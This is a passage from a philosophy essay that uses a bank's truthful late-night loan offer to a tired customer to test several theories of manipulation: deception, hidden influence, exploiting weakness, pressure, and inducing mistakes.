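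Gorin uses two further cases to argue this. In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To make you trust him, he spends that time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and telling you things you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In Global Warming, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting emissions, but she would lose if she centred her campaign on that. She asks pollsters which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and starts an emissions programme that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may well be the right ones, so people who voted for her because of them had good reasons. He thinks both speakers still manipulate their audiences.

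All three cases also involve a hidden aim. In Trust Me, no manipulation would remain without it. A speaker who gave you good advice for two months without planning to lie would be a good friend, and if he announced the lie in advance, you wouldn't believe it. Gorin says that you had good reason to trust the speaker, and that the planned lie gives you no reason to withhold that trust because he never gets to tell it. This seems too generous, because you came to believe that he was honest with you because he cared about honesty, and that was false from the start.

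Green's campaign depends on concealment too. A voter who opposes the emissions programme would want to know that it is the only thing Green really cares about, so her campaign works partly by selecting what to tell voters. James might have succeeded even if he had mentioned the inheritance. His arguments would have been no weaker, and Jacques, who follows arguments wherever they lead, might still have accepted them. It would then be less natural to say that James manipulated him, though what James did would be just as monstrous.

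Gorin shows that a speaker can't clear himself of manipulation just by pointing out that his reasons were good. But Gorin doesn't show that good reasons can be used to manipulate a clear-headed person who knows the speaker's aim. In the Disclosed version, Mara knows the bank's aim, but she isn't clear-headed.

### Timing

Since the offer is the same in all five versions, neither framing nor selection can explain why Mara would accept at 23:40 and decline at noon. An auditor would find nothing to object to in the bank's messages alone, and would also need to know when the bank sent them and what state its customers were in.

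Dr Rasmussin needs particular words to exploit Ms Jackson's bias, and he could undo the effect by adding that ninety per cent of patients survive. An extra sentence about the loan would not help Mara, because she already has all the facts but may be too tired to use them. Gorin's cases of good reasons differ from hers in another way, since Green's voters and Jacques reason as well as they ever do, while the bank in Exploiting is counting on Mara to reason worse than usual.

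In one respect, timing is milder than selection. Breakey says that the victim of rational manipulation can't put things right by taking a deep breath and thinking again, because the manipulator has interfered with the material he is thinking about. Mara, however, can go to bed and read the offer again at noon with everything she needs still there, provided that the offer is still open and it occurs to her to wait. An offer that lapses at midnight for no good reason is therefore considerably worse than one that stays open for a week, even if both are true and complete.

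The bank in Exploiting does omit its reason for writing now. Suppose that a manager sincerely believes the loan is right for Mara. He doesn't tell her that people accept more often after a failed payment, because he thinks this might make her hesitate for no good reason. This seems to meet Breakey's first four conditions. The fifth is harder to settle, because Mara expects a bank to promote its loans. But this offer includes the alternatives to borrowing, so it reads more like advice than an advertisement, and people expect an adviser to be frank. The bank's openness about instalments may therefore give Mara more reason to object to its silence about the timing.

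Breakey also suggests a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can't work when the other person understands and consents to it. Exploiting fails if adding the extra line from Disclosed would reduce acceptances to their noon level. If the line made no difference, the bank would do better on the test, but possibly only because its customers were too tired to use the warning.

### Is all manipulation deception?

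If the bank deceives Mara by hiding its reason for writing at 23:40, then Exploiting is not a case of pure truth-telling. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions and is prima facie immoral for that reason. This fits Trust Me well, since the speaker in that case hides his intention.

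Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, rejects both steps of the argument that all manipulation is deceptive. The first step is that manipulators always conceal what they are really trying to do. The second is that this concealment deceives other people by giving them false beliefs about the manipulator's state of mind.

Cohen challenges the first step with the example of a mother who objects to some trivial decision of her daughter's by bringing up everything she went through to raise her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, and it works anyway. Bělohrad responds to such examples by arguing that the victim may see through the manipulator, but the manipulator still couldn't say outright what she was doing. Cohen answers that some manipulators can, and cites evidence that placebo pills help even patients whose doctors tell them the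 pills are placebos. This is a strange example, because a doctor who explains the pills honestly to a willing patient hardly seems to be manipulating anyone. The mother is a better example because, even if she could never admit what she is doing, her daughter has no false belief about it, so it is hard to see whom she has deceived.

Bělohrad also says that open influence is really coercion. Cohen objects that an unfaithful husband could then escape all blame by showing that somebody had seduced him openly. He also mentions drug companies that send attractive representatives to charm doctors. The doctors know why they are getting so much attention, and many prescribe the drugs anyway, but nobody has forced them to.

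The second step matters more for Mara. Cohen distinguishes withholding information from deception, using a condition borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Carson. Withholding information can be deceptive if the speaker has promised to provide it, is professionally obliged to, or is clearly expected to. In Cohen's example, Nicole needs a shelf and asks her neighbour Isaac to build it. Isaac is a keen carpenter who has felt worthless since his stroke. He assumes that she wants his help, but her real purpose is to cheer him up. Cohen says that she manipulates him without deceiving him, because neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives.

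Isaac might not agree if he found out. But even if Cohen is wrong about Nicole, silence about a motive isn't obviously enough for deception on Bělohrad's own view. Bělohrad writes that a manipulator has to intentionally project an intention she doesn't have. So both philosophers should ask whether the bank does anything to make Mara believe it has some other purpose.

It could do this in words. If the offer began by saying that the bank was writing because it was worried about her, that would be an ordinary lie. The harder question is whether the timing can convey something false by itself. In his earlier paper, Cohen contrasts two ways of causing a false belief without words. One is Kant's example of a man who packs his suitcase in plain view so that others will think he is leaving. Everyone knows what packing means, so he has in effect told them something untrue. The other is a drug company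 that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm and will overrate the pills. A colour doesn't assert anything, so Cohen calls this manipulation but not deception. (*Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply to Cohen, argues that such cases are even more common than he suggests.)

A message sent at 23:40 could work like the suitcase or like the pill. Many people assume that a late-night message is urgent. In Exploiting nothing happens at midnight, so if Mara assumes the message is urgent and the bank was relying on that, the bank has told her something false without writing it down. In Needed the same assumption would be correct. But she may simply think, correctly, that the bank noticed her failed payment and wants to sell her a loan. The hour then works more like the colour of the pill, except that it need not give her any false belief.

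Under Carson's condition, the answer may also depend on who is writing. Mara would have more reason to feel deceived by a debt adviser who chose the moment for this purpose and didn't tell her, because people expect an adviser to be on their side. They expect this less of a lender, though more than of a stranger.

Cohen probably wouldn't be very troubled by a bank that manipulated Mara without deceiving her. He thinks deception is pro tanto wrong but manipulation isn't, and he lists picking "the opportune moment to make a request" among innocent everyday manipulations. He argues that we have a negative duty not to communicate falsehoods, whereas a duty to make sure other people judge soundly would be a positive one, and positive duties are weaker, if they exist at all. He allows that circumstances can strengthen them.

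But Mara could ask the bank not to go looking for a moment when her judgment is unsound, without asking it to make sure that she judges soundly. Like a request not to lie, this only asks the bank to refrain from something. Asking a colleague for a favour when he is in a good mood also seems quite different from waiting until he is exhausted, though Cohen's phrase covers both.

In an earlier paper, *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They told him nothing false. Noggle asks what makes manipulation wrong when it involves no deception. The same question applies to Mara's case in the Disclosed version, where the bank hides nothing.

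## Manipulation as exploiting a weakness

If the bank in Disclosed hides nothing, perhaps its fault is that it uses Mara's tiredness at all. Several accounts of manipulation treat the exploited weakness as central, which brings them close to the ordinary complaint that the bank took advantage of Mara at a low point when it offered her the loan. These accounts disagree about whether the exploiter must also hide something, and about how much the weakness matters by itself.

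### Rudinow's definition

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow published one of the earliest analyses of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with the idea that people try to manipulate others by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure from the list because he thought the clause about weakness already covered it. In his view, pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that they believe will leave the other person unable to resist.

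Pressure alone would be too broad a test for manipulation. An employer who offers overtime pay puts some pressure on the staff to stay late, and the electricity company's £40 fee puts pressure on everyone who owes it money. Neither has to find a weakness in anyone. But a manager who knows that one employee can't bear to disappoint people, and asks him in front of the whole team to stay late, is exploiting a weakness.

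Exploiting clearly meets Rudinow's definition, since the bank picks 23:40 because its customers are strained. Disclosed meets it too, because people can play on a weakness openly. Chance does not meet it, because the bank has no weakness in mind. Needed doesn't either, because the bank relies on a midnight fee that would matter just as much to a customer who was wide awake. In Learned, nobody supposed anything about Mara. But if a manager later looked at the figures, guessed that 23:40 worked because people were worn out, and left the schedule alone, the case would become Exploiting.

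The word "supposed" matters here. Attempts to replicate ego depletion suggest that a few minutes of effort probably weaken hardly anyone's self-control. A bank that believed otherwise and timed its offers accordingly would still be trying to manipulate its customers, even if it failed. That seems right about the bank, but it doesn't settle whether Mara was actually manipulated.

A common objection is that Rudinow counts both deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses as manipulation but never explains what the two have in common. A more important problem for Mara's case is that his account needs a clear idea of what a weakness is. Cohen describes someone who wants a colleague to be furious with Y over a blunder that Z committed. He knows that the colleague will suspect Y at once, so he reports everything accurately but names Z only several sentences in. By then the colleague is already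 angry with Y, and the truth doesn't fully calm him. As in Exploiting, every sentence is true and the speaker relies on timing. A quick temper is plausibly a weakness. But the beggar in the chocolate shop used the father's generosity and his wish to set his children an example. If those are weaknesses, so is any trait that a stranger can use. If they aren't, Rudinow must either accept that the beggar didn't manipulate the father or find some other weakness that the beggar played on, such as the father's embarrassment.

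### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues' definition requires covert influence, meaning influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of by trying to work out what was affecting her. The definition also mentions exploiting vulnerabilities, but they write in a longer article from the same year, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, that hiddenness is strictly the only necessary condition. Manipulators exploit vulnerabilities to influence people without their noticing. Targeting the influence at a particular person's vulnerabilities makes it more effective, which is an example of what Jongepier and Klenk call an aggravating factor.

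An example from Susser and colleagues shows how much their account of manipulation depends on the influence being hidden. A man loves martinis, worries about his weight and agrees that he shouldn't drink tonight. His friends secretly arrange to share articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. The articles may be accurate, and he does what he thinks best. Susser and colleagues still say that his friends have manipulated him, because he would feel that the decision wasn't really his if he found out why they had posted the articles.

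Mara can read the bank's message, and she knows that the bank wants to sell her a loan. The bank hides only its reason for the timing, and it isn't obvious that this is enough to make the message manipulative. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, doubts that anyone can say what an influencer has to reveal. It is unclear, for example, whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective.

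Susser and colleagues answer that it needn't, because people rely on assumptions that are usually correct. Anyone who sees such a picture can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking, and roughly how the picture might do that. An influence is hidden when it violates such assumptions. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would turn to drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

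A customer who receives a loan offer seconds after a failed payment will probably assume that the bank noticed she is short of money and is writing for that reason. In Exploiting, she would be wrong about why the bank chose that moment, so the influence is hidden. In Needed, she would naturally assume, correctly, that the bank is writing because of the midnight fee. In Chance, she may wrongly assume that the bank noticed her failed payment, but the bank didn't mean to mislead her, and Susser and colleagues count only influence that is hidden on purpose.

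They also discuss a case that is close to hers. Uber, the ride-hailing company, sent messages to drivers who tried to log off, telling them, for instance, that they were $10 away from making $330. These messages exploited people's attachment to goals, but Susser and colleagues judge that they weren't manipulative, since the company neither hid what it was doing nor targeted individual drivers to any great extent. They would worry if Uber secretly tied the earnings goals to drivers' bills coming due, so that the messages arrived when drivers were desperate. (They have no doubts about a comparable plan attributed to Facebook, which involved reaching teenagers when they felt insecure.)

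Judging manipulation by people's assumptions is a problem because assumptions change. If lenders wrote to worn-out customers so often that everyone knew why, Mara would guess the reason for the timing. By that test, the offer would no longer be manipulative, even though the bank would be doing the same thing and she would be just as tired.

The Learned case raises a different problem. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation takes place only if the influence actually affects the person's decision-making. Outsiders can rarely establish this, so they focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A bank that tells its software to pursue only acceptances might well expect the software to find customers' worst moments. But if manipulation requires someone to intend to hide the influence, it is unclear whether the software's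 result would count. Susser and colleagues would have to relax one of these requirements to give a firm verdict.

Their verdict on Disclosed is much clearer. The extra line reveals the only thing the bank was hiding, so the offer isn't manipulative. They argue that people who know someone is trying to influence them can weigh that knowledge against other considerations and guard against the influence. But this assumes they are able to, and Mara may be too tired to use the warning. On their account, the offer still isn't manipulative, because she could easily learn the reason by reading the line.

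Another martini example shows the same gap. This time the friends openly parade fine martinis in front of someone who loves them but ought not to drink. Susser and colleagues say this isn't manipulation. If he can't resist, his friends have coerced him, and if he can but doesn't, they have persuaded him with bad reasons. Neither description fits Mara in Disclosed very well. The bank hasn't coerced her, because Rudinow, whom they quote, says that only "heroism, madness, or something similarly extraordinary" could overcome an irresistible incentive, and turning down £200 requires nothing of the kind. But to say only that the bank persuaded her with bad reasons leaves out that it waited until she was less able to resist them.

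### Nagging and guilt trips

Open guilt trips, like the mother reminding her daughter of all she went through, count against both the hidden-influence view and Bělohrad's. Nagging does too. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month hides nothing, yet we commonly call him manipulative.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt-trip others openly were usually trying to do it covertly and failed. This is plausible for a parent who sighs and says not to worry about her. It doesn't explain the teenager, who wants his parents to know exactly what he is after.

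Gregory Whitfield has proposed a weaker condition than Bělohrad's, namely that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make those intentions deniable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this helps, since nagging may work, and may count as manipulation, even if the nagger couldn't plausibly deny what he is up to.

Whitfield's condition fits the bank better than it fits the teenager. Because Mara's payment has just failed, the bank in Exploiting can always claim that it wrote because she needed money. That excuse would be ideal for a lender that wanted to prey on tired people. In Disclosed, the bank gives up that excuse.

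A defender of the hidden-influence view could call nagging pestering rather than manipulation, since the word "manipulation" is loose enough to allow that. But relabeling does little to settle Disclosed, because the bank still chooses the moment when Mara is least able to refuse, whatever we call its conduct. Anyone who thinks this wrongs her has to object to the use of her weakness, and not only to the secrecy.

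### Whether a moment adds pressure

Some philosophers start from cases like nagging, which involve pressure more clearly than concealment. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants a good relationship with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. They count such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. Joel Feinberg similarly ranks influences by force, from outright compulsion through coercion and manipulation down to persuasion and simple requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes both accounts, notes that most of these writers treat pressure as only one form of manipulation.

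In the doctor's case, the pressure is that refusing would displease the doctor. Choosing a particular moment can also give refusal a bad consequence. Cohen describes a couple who disagree about a family camping trip. In the middle of the discussion, one of them calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and the children cheer. The other parent must now give in or disappoint them. The beggar in the chocolate shop also waited for an audience. But in Exploiting, Mara is alone with her phone, and swiping the offer away has no bad consequence for her that it wouldn't have had at noon.

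We could instead measure pressure by how hard it is for the person to refuse. The late hour may then add some, because tiredness can make refusing harder. But it adds as much in Chance as in Exploiting, so to distinguish the cases we would also have to consider what the bank intends. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver included intention in their 1992 description of manipulation as deliberately bringing pressure to bear on what the influencer presumes are the "manipulable features" of someone's motivation, with no real attempt to convince in good faith. By their description, the bank manipulates the person in Exploiting but not in Chance. This is very close to Rudinow's view, since the bank's offence is again that it aims at a weak spot.

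The Needed version is awkward for pressure accounts because it is the one in which refusing costs Mara most. She will owe another £40 at midnight. A defender can correctly reply that this pressure comes from the electricity company rather than the bank, but by that standard the bank doesn't pressure her in any of the other versions either. That would change if the bank sent the message again every ten minutes, or withdrew the offer at midnight for no reason.

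### Manipulation by degrees

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, proposes a cluster concept instead of a definition, with ten criteria, none of them necessary. The more criteria a case meets, the closer it is to typical manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a metaphor unites the criteria: to see something as manipulation is to see one person as operating another like a mechanism.

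The table applies the criteria to the loan case, assuming that Mara would have declined at noon in every version except Needed. Each "partly" counts as half a point in the total. The scores are open to argument, and Cohen himself thinks people recognise manipulation by perception rather than by adding up points.

| Criterion | Chance | Exploiting | Needed | Disclosed | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
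| Intention to operate her like a mechanism | no | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Intensity of that intention | no | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Getting into her head | no | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | no | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | partly | partly | no | partly | partly |
| Lack of transparency | no | yes | no | no | yes |
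| Unwanted effect on her | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Done for the influencer's sake | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Making her a pawn in a grand plan | no | partly | no | partly | partly |
| Low expectation of being influenced | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Total | 3 | 8½ | 1 | 7½ | 6½ |

Rational control gets "partly" because the bank didn't cause Mara's strain, and because the psychological evidence doesn't show how badly the strain affects her. The last criterion gets "partly" throughout because Mara is paying a bill rather than shopping, but people expect banks to promote loans. Needed gets "partly" for whose sake the bank acts, because the bank earns £24 but Mara also saves £16.

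Disclosed scores almost as high as Exploiting, because openness about the timing removes only one of the ten criteria. For Susser and colleagues, that openness means the bank isn't manipulating its customers at all. Someone might argue that a bank that warns its customers must be less intent on operating them like machines, and lower the score a little further. Disclosed could then score the same as Learned or lower, but still well above Chance.

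However, counting can score the same fact more than once. In Exploiting, the bank scores for its kind of intention, for getting into Mara's head and for exploiting a vulnerability, all because it chose the moment on the grounds that tired people accept more readily. Someone unsure whether this is exploitation also can't use the list to decide, because exploitation is one of the items on it. And a high score doesn't make an act wrong in Cohen's view. He considers it manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly, but sees nothing bad in that.

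### Exploiting a weakness or allowing for it

All influence relies on some regularity in how people think. A teacher puts the hardest lesson first because pupils get tired in the afternoon, and a nurse repeats her instructions because frightened patients forget them. Like the bank, they predict how people with limited attention will respond and plan what they say accordingly. If that were enough to count as exploitation, it would be almost impossible to explain anything well without manipulating someone.

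Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge exploits a vulnerability or tries to correct it. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified, because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice. Cohen, arguing against Noggle's similar verdict, replies that nothing is substandard about taking the salad in front of you. Attention is limited and lunch breaks are short, so it can be rational to settle for something good enough. If he is right, the cafeteria has no weakness to exploit. Some people who accept loans late at night may also be settling rationally, but someone who is too tired to compare a loan with paying in instalments is not.

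Requiring the influencer to correct the weakness also seems too demanding. The teacher does nothing to cure afternoon drowsiness and only works around it. A better test is whether the influencer needs the weakness. The teacher would be delighted if her pupils stayed alert all day, because their drowsiness is an obstacle and her lessons would go at least as well without it. The bank in Exploiting, however, benefits from its customers' tiredness and would lose sales if they never got tired.

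This test also helps with mixed motives, which most real lenders would have. Suppose a bank writes to customers after failed payments partly because they need money then and partly because they are worn down. If it would still write at that moment to a customer who was just as short of money but alert, it is mainly responding to her need, but if it would rather wait until she was worn down, it is exploiting her.

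Another of Cohen's examples fits the test well. Someone wants to jump the queue for a photocopier, has no good excuse and refuses to lie. So he asks to go first "because I have to make some copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. Cohen says research has found that this works just as well as a real reason. The speaker has given the listener no reason to let him go first, so he needs her not to notice that.

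In a harder example, Michael gives Rachel the excellent advice to take a master's degree and look for work later, because the job market is poor. He intends to do the same, but he knows that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plans by keeping a straight face and speaking without enthusiasm. Michael doesn't need Rachel's weakness and would be happier without it, so he is working around it, not exploiting it. Cohen thinks he is manipulative anyway, though some people would call his behavior tact. If Cohen is right, someone who only works around a weakness can still manipulate by what he hides in doing so.

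Cohen also imagines an indecisive friend who will obviously end up choosing a certain option, which is also the best one by his own standards. You rush and prod him until, anxious and irritated, he shouts that he'll take it. You caused his anxiety and relied on it, but he got what he would have chosen anyway before it was too late. So exploiting a weakness can benefit the person who has it. Similarly, a debt charity might write to Mara at 23:40, because worn-out people agree more readily, and urge her to ring the electricity company in the morning. The charity would be exploiting her tiredness just as the bank does. Saying so answers only the identification question, and the charity might still have a good defence when we ask whether it did anything wrong.

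Cohen prefers to let prevailing norms set the boundary, so smiling at a clerk is too normal to count as manipulation. This describes everyday judgements well. But if every lender wrote to customers after every failed payment, that would become normal too. It would be strange if this made the practice less manipulative, since the lenders would rely on their customers' exhaustion as much as before.

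For Learned, the answer depends on why 23:40 gets the most acceptances. Customers may need money most at that time, in which case the software has found a convenient time to offer loans. Or they may be too tired to say no, in which case the bank is profiting from a weakness without knowing it. Rudinow and Susser would hesitate to call such a bank a manipulator, since it never intended to use anyone's tiredness. But a bank that suspects the reason and prefers not to find out is hard to distinguish from the one in Exploiting.

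## Manipulation as causing a mistake or disregarding reasons

Mara's tiredness is a weakness, but she makes an error only if it leads her to do something she had better reason not to do, such as taking the loan without comparing it with paying in instalments. Several philosophers define manipulation by such errors rather than by the weakness behind them. Others look at how the influencer chose his method, and hold that he manipulates someone if he doesn't care whether the method helps her see her reasons.

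### Leading someone astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts levers in another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the relevant ones and ignore the rest. Her desires should match her view of what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and make her notice what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting, or further away if it is already off.

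Most of these ideals have nothing to do with truth, so a true message can lead someone away from them. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill fears that her employer is about to lay people off. She and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, and he reminds her of the trouble at work so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Jill already knows about the trouble, and Jack needn't exaggerate it. The trouble has no bearing on the holidays, but he wants her to focus on it.

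A loan offer could do the same. Suppose the bank added a line to Mara's offer pointing out that electricity companies can cut off customers who don't pay, though only after many months and several warnings. She might dismiss this at noon, but at 23:40 she might be unable to think about anything except the words "cut off", and so overlook the line about instalments. Her fear would then be out of proportion to a fact the bank had reported accurately. On Noggle's account, the bank acted manipulatively if it added the line to produce that reaction.

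The bank in Exploiting adds no such line, and everything in its offer is relevant. Its conduct is closer to another of Noggle's cases, in which Satan finds Christ fasting in the wilderness, reminds him of his hunger and points out that he could turn the stones into bread. Satan doesn't lie or hide what he is doing, but Noggle still counts tempting someone as manipulation, because the tempter tries to make the other person want most what that person believes he has less reason to do. Noggle adds in a note that a person may know that someone is tempting him and still give in, so Disclosed is manipulation too.

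At 23:39 Mara was only tired. She had no opinion about a loan, so she couldn't have been mistaken about one. The offer turned her general condition into a particular bad decision, and the bank was counting on that. So the bank can't excuse itself by saying that her levers were already out of place before it wrote. Jack would be no better if he had waited for an evening when Jill was already worrying about her job and then brought up the holidays.

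Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a different objection, that manipulators don't usually aim at errors. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where people will pick it up wants them to eat it, and if they choose it for poor reasons, that is only a side effect. The bank wants Mara to accept and would be just as pleased if she did so after careful thought. But this defence doesn't work well for the bank in Exploiting. Customers who would accept after careful thought would also accept at noon. The bank writes at 23:40 because people are strained then, and it hopes to gain customers who would decline if they thought carefully, so their failure to do so is the means by which it gains them.

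### Whose standard counts

Noggle judges a manipulator by the manipulator's own view of what would be ideal for the other person, and he gives two reasons. First, lying works the same way, since someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Second, a rule against manipulation would be of little use if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it, and an influencer can at least know his own intentions.

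But suppose a manager at the bank sincerely believes that people worry too much about small loans, and that a tired customer is finally honest with herself about what she wants. By Noggle's standard he isn't manipulating Mara, because he thinks he is moving her closer to the ideal. Noggle accepts results like this. When the philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser who persuades people by non-rational means, Noggle replied that an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying either. We can still criticise such people for what they believe or how they act. But under this standard, anyone who can convince himself of a convenient theory about his customers can rather easily avoid counting as a manipulator, and lenders have a strong motive to do that.

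Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". By this standard, the sincere manager manipulates Mara if the late hour makes her deliberate worse, whatever he believes about its effect.

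The objective standard is more lenient towards a bank that wrongly believes a few minutes of effort have used up its customers' self-control. If their deliberation is no worse than usual, on Hanna's view the bank hasn't manipulated them, while Noggle would say it acted manipulatively but failed. These verdicts are compatible, since Noggle's is about the bank's conduct and Hanna's is about what happened to its customers. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard applies.

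### Mistakes and weakness of will

In his later work, Noggle tries to give a single account of trickery and pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 "Mistake Account" treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, while someone who gives in to manipulative pressure shows weakness of will.

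This account fits the psychology of strain quite closely. Mara makes a mistake if tiredness leads her to weigh the reasons badly or to accept the loan against her own judgement. But if she weighs them well and still wants the loan, she has made no mistake, so the bank hasn't manipulated her, even if it hoped to.

The weakest part of the theory is its treatment of pressure. In one of Klenk's examples, Taylor needs a cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity where everybody drinks heavily. He abhors drinking but joins in because he feels he must to keep his place. In another, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself. Klenk considers both cases typical manipulation. Yet drinking may really be Taylor's best way to keep his housing, and Carola is surely right to eat the food. Both may give in because they have correctly judged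 the consequences of refusing. If so, they show no weakness of will, and it's hard to find any other mistake. This problem matters less for Mara, because the bank hasn't made the consequences of refusing any worse.

A mistake can also occur without a manipulator. Suppose a shopper misreads a clearly printed price of £90 as £50 and buys the coat. The label influenced him only because he made a mistake, but nobody manipulated him. In Chance, Mara reads the same words and makes the same mistake as in Exploiting, but the bank never thought about her condition. If inducing a mistake were enough for manipulation, Chance would have to count. The natural remedy is to add an intention, as Noggle did in 1996. But then the intention distinguishes Exploiting from Chance, since the mistake is the same in both.

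### The smell of cookies

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an early draft of a chapter she published in 2014, Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's original account and tests it on pairs of similar cases. In one pair, a homeowner bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make people more inclined to buy, and a bakery puts its fresh cookies in an open window for the same reason. Barnhill thinks only the homeowner is manipulating anyone, because the smell of cookies is an acceptable motive for buying cookies but a poor one for buying a house.

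The same distinction applies to timing. Suppose a takeaway restaurant sends out a true offer at half past eight on weekday evenings because many people are too tired to cook by then. It relies on tiredness as much as the bank in Exploiting does, and it would sell less if people were fresher. But the people who order aren't making a mistake, because being tired is a good reason to pay someone else to make dinner, though not to borrow £200. Similarly, writing to a widow because she is grieving isn't manipulative if the letter invites her to a bereavement group. It would be manipulative if the writer were selling expensive coffins and counting on her grief to stop her asking about the price.

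This also improves on the test of whether an influencer needs the other person's weakness. The restaurant needs its customers to be tired, but their tiredness gives them a reason to buy a meal, just as rain gives people a reason to buy an umbrella. We should also ask whether the strain gives the person a reason to do what the influencer wants, or only makes it harder for her to notice that she has none.

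Barnhill adds to the theory that manipulation must make a person fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically not in that person's self-interest, or is likely not to be in the present context. She bases this condition on a fictional example in which an adviser persuades a president to approve torture and start a war by telling him that looking tough will get him re-elected. The adviser himself thinks it appalling to decide such things on those grounds, so he is leading the president away from the ideal. Barnhill still calls this persuasion rather than manipulation, because the adviser appeals to the president's self-interest.

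The word "typically" matters, because people can manipulate someone for his own good. In another of Barnhill's cases, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg. He smiles and takes it. He is better off, but Barnhill still counts this as manipulation. Presumably, people who let a flirtatious remark settle medical questions will usually do badly.

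Barnhill also restates the definition in terms of weakness, and includes "contextual" weaknesses, which are traits that normally aren't weaknesses but are in the circumstances. Mara's dislike of going to bed with a job unfinished might be an example. On most evenings it gets her bills paid, but it makes her easy to persuade when a lender writes just after a payment has failed.

The draft requires that the influencer act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version of the definition from the published chapter that doesn't contain the word "intentionally". Read literally, that version could include Chance, because it would be enough that the offer influenced Mara directly and that she fell short in a way that usually serves people badly.

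### A loan that is good for her

Suppose the loan is good for Mara. She has applied for a flat, and the landlord will turn down anyone with an overdue bill. She knows this, but at 23:40 she isn't thinking of it. She accepts because she wants the evening to be over. At noon she would have declined because she hates being in debt, and she would have lost the flat. The bank knows none of this and is writing for the same reason as in Exploiting.

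Massimo Renzo's definition deals with this case most directly. In a 2025 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. Mara falls short in the second way, because her excellent reason to take the loan plays no part in her decision.

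The other accounts reach the same verdict for different reasons. On Noggle's 1996 account, the bank resembles a liar whose lie happens to be true. On Hanna's view, Mara reaches a better decision through worse deliberation. Barnhill would compare her to the patient who takes his medicine, since borrowing to end a bad evening is usually unwise. The Mistake Account's verdict may be the least certain. If Mara thinks she ought to decline and accepts anyway, she is weak-willed, even though she was wrong about the flat. But if only choices that leave a person worse off count as mistakes, she hasn't made one.

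A bank can't clear itself of manipulation by surveying its customers and finding that most are glad they borrowed. They might have been lucky, or had good reasons to borrow that the bank did nothing to help them see.

Renzo's idea of interference fits the bank less well than it fits someone who distracts or frightens his victim. Suppose a chess player insists on starting at once because he has learned that his opponent just got off an overnight flight. He has chosen a time when his opponent's thinking will be at its worst, but he hasn't done anything to impair it. Some would call that interference and others would call it taking advantage. Renzo also describes manipulation as exploiting a person's capacity to act for reasons in order to undermine her own efforts. This fits the bank better, because the bank needs Mara to read the offer, make a decision and tap the screen.

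### Reasons as levers

All of these accounts depend on something going wrong in Mara, or on the bank intending it to. Claudia Mills argues that manipulators care whether a reason works, and so treat reasons as "causal levers". Her point suggests looking instead at how the bank decided what to do.

Her other claim, that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones, doesn't cover every case. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, an early working draft, objects that some manipulators offer no reasons. He imagines someone who smokes in front of a person who has just quit smoking, leaves cigarettes where he will find them and makes his life stressful. None of this is an argument for smoking. The timing in Exploiting is similar, because the bank expects the late hour to help but doesn't present it as a reason to borrow.

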